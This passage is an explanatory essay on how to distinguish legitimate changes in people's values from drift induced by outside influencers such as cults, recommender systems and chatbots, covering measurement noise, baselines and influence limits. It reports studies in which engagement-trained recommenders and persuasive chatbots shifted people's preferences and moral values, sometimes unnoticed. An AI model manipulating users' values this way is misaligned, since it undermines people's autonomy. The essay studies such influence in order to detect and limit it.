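# Telling legitimate preference change from induced value drift in humans

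## What it means for values to change legitimately

People's values change over their lives. A child who wanted to be a vet grows up caring more about music, and an adult who has eaten meat for decades comes to think it wrong. Most changes like these are ordinary, and many are welcome. Other changes happen because someone has used deception, pressure or dependence to make a person care about what suits somebody else. Telling the two apart is mainly a problem for the philosophy of autonomy, which studies what makes a person's choices and values her own. AI researchers have taken it up more recently because recommender systems and chatbots now affect what many people want.

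In *Premise one* and the essays that follow it, Nora Ammann (2023) describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it at first and sleeps through parts of a concert he attends with a jazz-loving friend. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles to pay attention at first, but eventually he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to produce it in its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz. A recommender system (the software that picks what a video site shows next) keeps showing them videos about the joys of jazz, and a few weeks later they are obsessed, going to concerts and reading books on the subject.

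Most people will say Daniel's change is fine and Elsa's is not, and will hesitate over Finley. All three love jazz, so the preference itself can't explain those different reactions.

### The basic terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another at a particular time, as when Daniel would rather hear a quartet tonight than stay in. A *value* is a lasting, general view of what matters, and it guides preferences across many situations. The literature uses "preference" more loosely. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, count as a preference any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use the word for four layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values. A finding that "preferences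 shifted" may therefore concern anything from a week's clicks to a person's view of fairness, and readers may want to check which.

A *legitimate change* is a change of preferences or values that happens through an acceptable process, whatever its content. *Induced drift* is a change of values that an outside influence produces through an unacceptable process. The *influencer* is the person, institution or AI system whose effect is in question. The cult, the recommender and Daniel's friend are all influencers. A *marker* is an observable feature of a change that someone offers as evidence that it is legitimate or induced. These definitions don't cover every case. When someone's values shift after a head injury, there is no influencer, but it also sounds odd to call the process acceptable. Ammann leaves open whether every change is either legitimate or induced, and allows that legitimacy may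 come in degrees.

A change in what someone wants is not always a change in their values. Someone who wants a yellow box because it holds chocolates loses interest when the box turns out to be empty, but their values stay the same. A sceptic could say this of every apparent change in values. Perhaps Daniel has only discovered a new route to pleasure, which he valued all along. Ammann answers that one can always posit a deeper, unchanging value behind any change, and that a theory that can fit every case this way explains none of them. She adds that people meet situations they had never conceived of, and can hardly have held a view about them in advance. The dispute matters less than it seems to for someone judging a case, because even if Elsa's deepest value was always pleasure or belonging, the cult has changed what she lives by, and they still have to ask how it did so.

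### Why the process decides

Suppose one tried to judge the three changes by their results. Somebody's values have to do the judging, and the obvious candidates are the person's own. But the change has altered those. *Dynamic Reward Markov decision processes*, the formal models that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) introduces, make the difficulty exact. In an ordinary model of this family an agent acts, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the move. The new models add a parameter $\theta$ for what the person currently cares about, and let it move along with the world:

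$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the AI system's action, so the formula gives the probability of each new world together with each new set of cares. Write $e$ for a single event: a state of the world, the system's action and the state that follows. One and the same event can then receive two scores:

$$R_{\theta}(e) \neq R_{\theta'}(e)$$

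Let $\theta$ be Daniel's values in his bored phase and $\theta'$ his values now. An evening at a jazz club scores badly under $\theta$ and well under $\theta'$, and the definition doesn't determine which score counts. It doesn't determine this for Elsa either, which is a problem because the cult benefited her when judged by her new values.

The way a change came about depends much less on that choice, if at all, and people also care about it separately. Franklin and colleagues call preferences about how one's preferences form "preference-change preferences". They argue that a person can end up with the very preferences she wanted and still have a complaint about the route. Someone might be glad to love jazz and still object to the drugs that made her love it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) distinguishes self-development,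 which a person starts herself by gathering knowledge or experience, from manipulation, which is a deliberate change by an outside party without the target's permission. On that account, a person can be manipulated even if the influence isn't hidden and she knows exactly how the technique works.

Judging a change in values by its process doesn't settle whether the new values are good. A man might read widely, argue with everyone he knows and reason his way into a cruel view of the world, and his change could still be legitimate. A cult might make its members kinder by means that nobody should accept. Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. There too, a fair process can have a bad result, as when a fair election produces a terrible government.

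### Who steers the change

Ammann proposes that how acceptable a process is depends on how far the person directs it and how far she remains able to slow, halt or redirect it. Daniel chose to start, and in any week he could have gone back to the music he already liked. Elsa may have chosen her first few meetings with the cult just as freely, but from then on its methods exploited her psychological weak points and undermined her ability to leave or reconsider. Finley never set out to change. They could have closed the app on any evening, though the system serves a company's commercial interests and may encourage compulsive viewing, which weakens that ability somewhat. Ammann concludes that Finley's case shares features with both of the others.

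Finley also shows that one part of the criterion can be met without the other, since a person may be able to stop a process they didn't begin. Ammann says that self-determination does not settle everything, and she offers the criterion as a starting point to be tested on parenting and education. These look like hard tests, because a six-year-old doesn't direct her schooling and can't halt it. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and other institutions set out to instil values such as fairness and tolerance and treat this as part of their job. Read strictly, the criterion would condemn most moral upbringing. A plausible repair is to ask whether the process builds the child's ability to steer later on. This would distinguish a decent school from a cult, but it is a different criterion from the one Ammann states.

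A reader of the essays also raised the case of a change that a person accepts now, and would still accept if she knew more and had thought for longer, but that nobody can stop once it has begun. The reader compared it to a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway risks injury. Such a change fails the criterion and yet seems acceptable, so the reader suggested separating legitimacy, which would depend only on the nature of the change, from acceptability, which would also depend on the person's opinion. Ammann saw the appeal of this, since people are sometimes better off committing themselves to see a thing through. But she doubted that the approval of an imagined wiser self could be relied on, because there may be several such selves and nobody knows what they would accept. She also granted that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that magically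 made everyone in the world peaceful, unless pressing it somehow secured legitimacy for all the people it affected. She would rather accept that drawback than face what might happen without the criterion.

This doesn't fully resolve the bridge example. A woman who has looked at the bridge and knows she can't turn round on it has controlled the process at the only point where she could, and it seems wrong to give her no credit for that. This reasoning doesn't make Elsa's change legitimate, because she agreed only to some meetings and the cult supplied the rest. It seems that the less control a person keeps afterwards, the better informed their initial choice has to be. That requirement is hard to meet for experiences such as parenthood, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative because people can't foresee how they will be changed by them.

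### Blocked change

An influencer can also go wrong by preventing change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop version of Ammann's argument, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. Failing to help Daniel discover jazz surely doesn't wrong him, but Ammann argues that a society takes away people's freedom if it systematically or arbitrarily keeps them from taking up pursuits that might change them. By freedom she means both protection from arbitrary power and having a say in the shape of one's own life. She adds John Stuart Mill's argument that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have so often been wrong about what is right or valuable.

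The blocking can happen without any prohibition. Ammann describes one mechanism, based on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. What people value directs what they notice. When they replace a rich value with an explicit measure, such as a good education with a grade average, the boundary of their attention sharpens and they stop noticing things the measure leaves out, such as curiosity or wisdom. They then have fewer chances to see that the measure is incomplete and correct it. Ammann presents this as a tendency with exceptions. She expects AI to strengthen it, and gives the example of George, who asks an assistant which hobby to take up. If the assistant works from the values George already has, or tries to make him more predictable, he is less likely to come across anything he would have had to learn to love.

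By the definitions above, nothing has drifted in George's case. That makes it hard to detect, because there is no change to examine.

### Stability as evidence

Because manipulation changes what people want, someone whose preferences have stayed the same can seem to have escaped it. Politics offers some support for this idea. In *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism*, Pan and Xu (2025) point out that autocrats have incentives to keep stable preferences from forming, since such preferences can strengthen challengers and limit a ruler's choice of policy. This can make settled views look like a sign of independence from people who want control.

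Two sources come close to treating preference change itself as an indicator of induced drift. *Preference Authenticity*, an entry in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that covers AI safety, lists preference stability as a key measurement of how far people's preferences reflect genuine values, along with reflective endorsement and exposure to manipulation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made a more precise proposal in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They considered using users' initial preferences as the safe reference point and flagging any departure from them for further investigation, an approach they called "very crude". They also observed that people routinely change in ways nobody objects to, and that a system that tried to keep preferences fixed would itself be undesirable. They then considered other reference points for measuring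 how far preferences had shifted.

Their caution is justified, because stability misleads in both directions. Daniel fails the test, but so does a woman who used to think honesty meant saying nothing false and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that values normally change over a lifetime. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, while older adults give more to close relationships. A check that counted all these changes as damage would detect the effects of age as much as those of influence.

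George passes a test of stability with a perfect score, and Elsa may pass too if her values are first measured after the cult has changed them. An influencer who wants a lasting effect will want the new values to be stable. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral values in an intended direction, and the shifts persisted. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as a neutral one, so most seem not to have noticed the attempt. A researcher who met them only afterwards would have seen people with steady values and no complaints. Carroll and colleagues found something similar in simulations. They designed artificial users who chose more predictably in some regions of taste than in others. A recommender trained to maximise long-run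 engagement drove those users away from their initial preferences and into one region, where their tastes could easily be mistaken for settled ones.

Stability alone is therefore a poor marker of legitimacy. A record of a person's values that begins before the influencer arrived is still useful, because a sudden shift is a reason to look for a cause.

### If every value has an outside cause

One objection is that all preferences have outside causes. Daniel had a friend who loved jazz, and his hunch that the music might be worth the trouble perhaps came from a culture that treats jazz as serious art. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research on how people construct their preferences through contact with tools, media and one another. Even asking about a preference helps to form it: people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching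 death rate. In the discussion of Ammann's essays, one reader suggested that people hold many of their current values, from national glory to professional success, because leaders and employers found those values useful. The objector argues that if an outside cause makes a change illegitimate, no change is legitimate, and if it doesn't, we have no grounds for objecting to what the cult does.

The second step is mistaken, because beliefs also have outside causes and nobody infers that all beliefs are equally good. Suppose one person believes it is raining because she looked out of the window, and another because a hypnotist told him so. These causes differ in kind, since looking out of the window would have produced a different belief on a dry day. Daniel's friend and Elsa's cult differ in the same way. The friend influenced Daniel through his own listening and judgement, which could have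 led him to a different conclusion, whereas the cult's methods were designed to prevent that in Elsa's case.

This only partly answers the objection. Daniel's upbringing shaped the judgement he brings to jazz, and if that upbringing was a kind of indoctrination, then his steering is suspect too. Pushing the question back a generation only repeats it. But we can take the person as she was before a particular change and ask whether a particular influence worked through the abilities she had then or bypassed them. This lets us assess the change, though not her starting point. Cases like Finley's will stay unclear, but that is no reason to abandon the verdict on Elsa.

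To judge an actual case, an evaluator first has to establish that the person's values changed at all, and then find out what caused the change. The next step is to test whether the change responds to reasons, whether the person can undo it, whether she endorses it both before and after it happens, and whether it lasts once she has heard the opposing arguments. The evaluator then has to combine the results and ask which of them would still count if the influencer had known the tests in advance.

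## Checking that a person's values have changed at all

An evaluator who suspects that a chatbot or a cult has changed someone's values first needs evidence that the values are different now. The usual evidence is a questionnaire that the person fills in twice. But her answers can differ even if nobody has influenced her. The questions may measure values imprecisely, she may have had different values in mind each time, or she may have changed as most people do with age.

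### How questionnaires measure values

Most research on value change builds on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who holds that people everywhere recognise the same basic values but rank them differently. He originally listed ten values and later 19, and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, so people who care about one tend to care about the other, while values on opposite sides conflict. Power, for example, is opposite universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

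The values form four groups in two opposing pairs. *Openness to change* (independence, novelty and pleasure) is opposite *conservation* (security, conformity and tradition), and *self-enhancement* (achievement and power) is opposite *self-transcendence* (care for other people and the natural world). Schwartz also divides the circle into two halves, *personal focus* (openness to change and self-enhancement) and *social focus* (conservation and self-transcendence).

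Schwartz's current questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, contains 57 short portraits of a person, three for each of the 19 values. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). A portrait in an older version describes someone who thinks it important to be very successful and hopes others will recognise her achievements. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) explains that Schwartz assumed people find it easier to compare themselves with a character than to rate abstract words.

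Some people give high ratings to everything. Someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3, since neither puts any value above another. Researchers therefore *centre* the scores by subtracting each person's average rating from their score on each value. If a woman averages 4 overall and gives achievement a 5, her centred score for achievement is +1. If she rates everything half a point higher next month, her centred score is still +1.

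Centred scores add up to roughly zero, so when one goes up, others have to go down. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an example from an experiment with chatbots. After the conversations, people's uncentred ratings for self-transcendence had hardly changed, but their centred scores fell because they rated the portraits higher on average and centring subtracts that average. The centred scores alone would suggest that people had started to care less about others. An evaluator should look at both sets of scores before saying that a value has weakened.

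### Noise

Rahman and colleagues needed to measure the same people three times without repeating a portrait, so they split the questionnaire into three blocks of 19. To check that the blocks were interchangeable, they had 100 other people answer all three in one sitting. Agreement between blocks averaged 0.76, where 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across the four groups of values. About a quarter of the variation in a single block's scores therefore comes from the choice of questions and how people happened to answer them.

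That figure leaves out day-to-day variation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite earlier studies in which people answered twice. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 on average after six weeks and at 0.56 after one to two years. Some of those people had presumably changed, so the gap between these correlations and 1 isn't all noise.

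Moral judgements about particular cases also fluctuate. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and any past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions, about two days apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

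On average, participants gave an answer other than their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and much less consistent when the features were evenly split. Nobody had tried to persuade them. So if someone gives the kidney to one patient on Monday and to the other on Thursday, that is very weak evidence that their values have changed, especially if the choice is close.

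Keswani and colleagues then tried to separate inconsistent answers from a changed way of deciding. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how heavily the person weighed each feature. They then ran each person's models on the same 10,000 random pairs and measured how often the predictions agreed, after allowing for agreement by chance. If someone wavers on close calls but weighs the features as before, her answers will vary but the models from her different sessions should still agree. If her weights change, the models should disagree more often.

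Agreement between models fell a little as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Noise alone should reduce agreement as much after two days as after eight, so this suggests that some people really were changing. It is harder to identify which people changed. The researchers split the participants at the midpoint of each measure, which gave 147 people who were steady on both, 153 who were unsteady on both, 49 with steady answers but unsteady models, and 55 with the reverse. We can't infer from these counts how many people changed, because a midpoint split labels about half the sample unsteady no matter how much people change. The two measures are also correlated (0.65). Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so a person who answers erratically will probably get a different model each time, even if her values haven't changed.

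The participants with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and cutting corners, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues want an AI system to follow the second kind of change and ignore the first, but they concede that one can rarely tell which kind has occurred from a person's choices alone.

### Ordinary change over the years

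Panel studies, which question the same people over many years, give a rough idea of how much values normally change, using two main measures. *Rank-order stability* is a correlation that shows whether the people who cared most about security, for example, are still the ones who care most about it. *Mean-level change* is change in the average. An influence that moved everyone equally far in the same direction would change the average but not rank-order stability.

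Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues used a German panel of highly educated peace activists and sympathisers, surveyed every three and a half years from their late twenties to their mid-forties.

| Time between measurements | Correlation | Source |
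|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.75 | Earlier studies that Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite |
| One to two years | 0.56 | Earlier studies that Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite |
| One to three years | 0.53 | Leijen and colleagues |
| Three and a half years | 0.48 to 0.69 | Smallenbroek and colleagues |
| Twelve years | 0.44 | Leijen and colleagues |

Noise is probably the main reason these correlations are low for something that psychologists call stable. In the Dutch data, the correlation was 0.53 for surveys one year apart and almost the same for surveys three years apart. If real change were responsible, the longer gap should have lowered it more. Noise reduces the one-year and twelve-year correlations by about the same factor, so dividing the twelve-year figure (0.44) by the one-year figure (0.53) gives a rough estimate of the correlation between people's underlying values twelve years apart.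 That estimate is about 0.83, or somewhat less if people had already changed during the first year.

Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The correlation averaged 0.48 for people who were in their early twenties in 2008, and 0.64 for baby boomers, who were then 54 on average. A changed ranking is therefore less surprising in a young adult than in someone in their fifties. But the baby boomers varied widely, and a quarter of them had correlations below 0.52.

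Average value scores change very slowly. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed 10,860 members of the same Dutch panel, aged 25 to 70, over up to 11 years. Universalism changed fastest, rising by about 0.02 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). Stimulation and achievement fell by 0.015 a year, and three of the seven values studied had no detectable trend. The German activists changed at a similar pace, with their conservation scores rising by about 0.4 standard deviations in 18 years. Their openness to change dipped during their thirties and then recovered, so an evaluator with only the first and last surveys would have concluded that it had not changed.

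An average can change slowly even if some individuals change quickly, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute about half of all the variation in their data to differences within the same person over time, and they describe this as value change. That seems to overstate the change, because individual differences in steady trends explain only 1% to 2% of the variation, and the rest of the within-person variation must include a good deal of measurement error and passing fluctuation.

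### A shift that faded within one task

A person's lasting values can stay the same while the weight she gives them in a particular judgement changes. What she has just read or discussed can bring some values to mind and not others. Rahman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could have this effect unintentionally.

The researchers recruited 200 US adults and asked them to advise strangers on three dilemmas. The dilemmas came from real Reddit posts and set personal aims against obligations to other people. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in one block of the questionnaire. The researchers varied the order of the dilemmas and the order of the blocks so that neither order could explain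 the results.

Only the second dilemma involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text about it in the same interface, with 50 people in each group. The fixed text restated considerations already in the dilemma. The conversations ran for five messages or ten minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people reason without recommending anything, and the instructions didn't name any values.

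All three chatbot groups moved toward personal focus. Compared with the people who read the fixed text, the shift was 0.43 points on the six-point scale for ChatGPT ($d = 0.51$ standard deviations), 0.38 for Claude ($d = 0.46$) and 0.31 for Gemini ($d = 0.37$). The movement came mostly from higher self-enhancement scores. At the Dutch panel's rate of change, an average score would take about 20 years to move this far, and young Dutch adults were moving the other way, toward social focus.

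How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot didn't reliably predict how far their values moved. But their advice did reflect the conversation, sharing more words and ideas with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma.

The effect had faded after the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. The differences from the control group lay between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant, partly because the control group had also drifted toward personal focus. The chatbot groups had not fully returned to their own starting point, and still kept somewhat more than half of their movement around the value circle. But the comparison with the control group is the right one for judging the chatbots' effect, because the drift may come from working through several such dilemmas in a row.

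By the last questionnaire, people in the chatbot groups also differed less from one another in how strongly they ranked their values than people in the control group did, though they had not come to share a ranking. An evaluator who looked only at average scores would have missed this difference, which is partly due to a growing spread in the control group.

The follow-up is good evidence that a shift in value priorities can appear and largely disappear within half an hour. Researchers who measured values only right after the chat might have reported a change of values, but they would have found no effect if they had measured only at the end of the session. Some of the effect may have remained, because with groups of 50 the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, and could easily have missed one of 0.1 or 0.2. The last task also used a new dilemma, so the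 shift may have faded because the topic changed rather than because time passed. Perhaps people would have shown the same tilt again if they had returned to the dilemma they had discussed.

A half-hour test also can't show what months of daily use would do. Rahman and colleagues leave open whether repeated shifts add up or wear off as people get used to the system. Some effects clearly last longer than half an hour. They mention a 30-minute exercise, designed to make people value helping others, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. The chatbot experiment on moral values described earlier tested people again after two weeks.

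By the definitions used here, Rahman and colleagues found a change in value priorities, with no sign that anyone's lasting values changed. The change can still matter, because the values active during a decision predict the choice especially well, and people often consult a chatbot while they are deciding. Someone who accepts a job during such a shift will still have the job after the shift has faded.

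### What can be seen in one person and what only in a group

Suppose Ruth fills in one 19-portrait block before she starts using a chatbot and a different block a month later. How far would her score have to move before we could say the change wasn't just noise?

Take the average reliability of 0.76 and measure everything in standard deviations. Noise then makes up 0.24 of the variance of each score. The difference between two scores contains the noise of both, so its noise variance is 0.48. Noise alone will stay within 1.96 times the square root of that figure 95% of the time:

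$$1.96\sqrt{2 \times (1 - 0.76)} \approx 1.36$$

Ruth's score has to move by about 1.36 standard deviations before the change stands out from measurement noise. A shift of 0.4, about the size that Rahman and colleagues found, is far too small. If 100 people had all truly moved by 0.4, about eight would pass the threshold in the right direction, mostly because noise happened to push their scores the same way. Among 100 people who hadn't moved at all, two or three would also pass it in that direction.

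The estimate is, if anything, optimistic, because the 0.76 comes from a single sitting. Judging whether Ruth has changed more than people ordinarily do in a year or two requires the correlation of 0.56, which raises the threshold to 1.84.

Longer questionnaires help only modestly. All three blocks together have a reliability between 0.85 and 0.94, which lowers the line to somewhere between 0.7 and 1.1. Lowering it to 0.4 would take a reliability of about 0.98. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, that means about 15 blocks, or 285 portraits. Ruth would have to answer that many both before and after, and the test would still miss half the people whose true shift was exactly 0.4.

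In groups, individual noise largely averages out. Suppose researchers measure two groups once, after one of them has used the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need this many people in each group:

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.4^2} = 98$$

If researchers also measure everyone beforehand, they can subtract the initial differences between people. With a reliability of 0.76, the number of people needed then drops to about 47 per group, close to the 50 that Rahman and colleagues used.

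A group average doesn't show who moved. A mean shift of 0.4 standard deviations could come from everybody moving by that amount, or from one person in five moving by two standard deviations while the rest stayed put. In the second case, those few people would be easy to spot. Rahman and colleagues found no increase in the spread between people straight after the conversations, which is weak evidence that many people moved a little.

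Some value drift can be shown in a population but never in a particular person, at least with questionnaires that people would be willing to fill in. Elsa's change may well be large enough to see if somebody measured her values before she met the cult, but Ruth's probably isn't. If a chatbot shifted the values of a million users by 0.4 standard deviations, a researcher with 200 volunteers would have a good chance of proving the effect, even though hardly any of the users could prove that their own values had changed.

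## Finding out what caused the change

Suppose a survey finds that people who started using a chatbot in January care more about achievement by June. The chatbot may have caused the change, or many of them may have just started a new job, which made them more ambitious and gave them a reason to use the chatbot. To choose between these explanations, an evaluator has to estimate the *baseline*, meaning how the same people's values would have developed without the influencer (here, the chatbot). The evaluator can't observe the baseline directly, because these people did use the chatbot.

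### Estimating the baseline

The most reliable method is to keep a randomly chosen group of people away from the influencer and compare them with a group who are not kept away. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in age, ambition and everything else, so a clear difference between them later probably comes from the influencer. Kanwal and Tran cite a trial in which randomly chosen Facebook users deactivated their accounts before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. The trial measured the effect of leaving Facebook, which could differ from the effect of never having joined, because some of the earlier influence may outlast the account.

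Evaluators often can't assign people at random, and in some cases, such as cults, it would be unethical. They can instead survey the same people repeatedly and compare changes in those who came under the influence with changes in those who didn't. If chatbot users' achievement scores rose by 0.3 points and non-users' scores rose by 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.2. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the chatbot. Two or more earlier surveys can show whether the groups had been changing at the same rate, but a new job that starts at the same time as the chatbot use will still distort the estimate. A before-and-after comparison without non-users is weaker still, because people can drift without the influence being studied, as Rahman and colleagues' control group did.

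A group comparison can also help estimate how likely it is that an influence changed a particular person. Suppose 30 of 100 chatbot users became markedly more ambitious, compared with 20 of 100 similar non-users. If the chatbot never prevented anyone from becoming ambitious, about 10 of those 30 would not have changed without it, so the chance that any one of them changed because of it is about a third. For Elsa the chance would be much higher. If 90 of 100 recruits came to venerate jazz, compared with 5 of 100 similar people whom the cult never approached, then probably 85 of the 90 would not have done so without the cult.

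### Simulating a baseline

When there is no comparison group, researchers can try to model how people would have developed. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues worked out a way to do this for recommender systems. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, and the item she picks as a list of the same length, $x_t$. To calculate her engagement with the item, $x_t^{\top}u_t$, they multiply the matching entries and add up the results.

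One method is to train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what they picked. The model estimates each user's current preferences and uses them to predict her next choice. It can then simulate how she would respond to a different recommender. In each round, the new recommender offers some items, the model predicts which one she picks, and that choice is added to her history. A variant first estimates the preferences she had when she joined and simulates how they develop from there. Without that step, the baseline would include any changes the old recommender had already caused.

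Ideally, the baseline would show how a user's tastes would develop if she knew about everything on offer and had full control over her own development. No data exist on such people, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a user who sees randomly chosen items. They call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They then measure how far a recommender $\pi$ moves people from this path or from another one they consider safe:

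$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

$u_t^{\pi}$ is the preferences the user develops under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preferences she would have developed on the safe path. The formula compares how engaging she finds the items she picked with how engaging she would have found them with the safe-path preferences.

Suppose Finley's only relevant preferences are for jazz and cooking. After weeks with the recommender, these are 0.9 for jazz and 0.1 for cooking, while random videos would have left them at 0.3 and 0.5. Each jazz video adds $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ to $D$. Finley's loss of interest in cooking adds nothing if the system shows only jazz, and a cooking video would add $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$, reducing the total. $D$ therefore measures how far a recommender has changed people to suit what it shows them, and it can miss other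 changes.

To discourage such shifts, Carroll and colleagues train recommenders to maximise a sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\, x_t^{\top}u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{random}}\right]$$

The first term is ordinary engagement. The second scores the same items by the user's initial preferences $u_0$, and the third by the preferences she would have developed if she had been shown random items. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the second and third terms count, and the experiments weighted all three terms equally. The table gives the results for simulated users and two recommenders that plan for the long run.

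| Preferences used to score the items | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Those users developed under the recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender left people highly engaged with items that their earlier selves would not have cared for. The second avoided this, though its scores in the last two rows improved partly because its training rewarded them. Engagement was about 30% lower, a loss that a company would surely notice, although Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight.

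Those figures rely on full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers used their trained model instead, it still ranked the two kinds of recommender correctly, but it overrated the manipulative kind. One recommender trained on engagement alone scored −1.83 by the preferences that users would have developed with random items, but the model estimated that score at +1.48. An evaluator who relied on the model would have concluded that these users were seeing items they would have liked anyway. Real people are also more complicated than simulated ones, and nobody can check the model against their true baseline.

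### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran turn the comparison into a rule, which they call *bounded influence*. It compares an AI system's actual way of behaving, $\pi$, with a reference way of behaving, $\pi_0$. If $\theta_t$ stands for a person's preferences at time $t$, the gap between the two paths is

$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance between the expected preferences. The rule sets a limit $B$ on the total gap and a limit $\delta_{\max}$ on the gap at each step:

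$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t) \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

Suppose we track how much a user values achievement, from 1 to 6, and set $B = 1.0$ and $\delta_{\max} = 0.5$.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | |
| With assistant A | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | |
| Gap for A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
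| With assistant B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | |
| Gap for B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Assistant A exceeds only the total limit, while Assistant B exceeds only the monthly limit, in month 4.

The limit per step restricts how far the person is from the reference path at each moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. If assistant B had raised the score to 3.7, the whole jump would have happened in one month and still passed. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows from one month to the next.

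The total also counts a lasting shift again at every step. With monthly measurements, a permanent gap of 0.1 uses up the whole budget in ten months; with weekly measurements, it does so in ten weeks. It may be reasonable to count a lasting influence more heavily than a brief one, but $B$ means little until the time step and the period are fixed.

The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that raised half its users by a full point and lowered the other half by the same amount would have a gap of zero. This could happen, since the chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* pushed people in both directions. Measuring each person's distance from the reference before averaging would fix this.

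### Who chooses the reference

The result depends heavily on $\pi_0$, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest minimal intervention as the reference in some settings, and a human tutor in education. They also concede that a reference without intervention fails when people's existing path reflects discrimination, addiction or violence. If a man drinks more every year until an app helps him stop, the rule would count his recovery as excessive influence under that reference, because the app has taken him far from where he was heading. If the reference is a good addiction counsellor, the same app may pass easily. Choosing the reference therefore already involves a judgement about which changes are acceptable.

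A company that chooses its own reference can choose one that makes its influence look small, such as the previous version of its chatbot. If each version shifts users by another 0.1 points, every comparison looks harmless, but after ten versions users have moved a full point. It seems better for someone other than the company to choose the references before the first release and to report results against more than one. Once most people use chatbots, though, there may be few unexposed people left to compare with.

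### The swap test

A *swap test* avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need an unexposed group. Researchers split similar people into two groups and expose them to influencers that push in opposite directions. If thinking about a question for an hour changes people's answers, it should do so in both groups, so it wouldn't explain a difference between them. If each group ends up closer to its own influencer's position than the other group does, the choice of influencer caused the difference.

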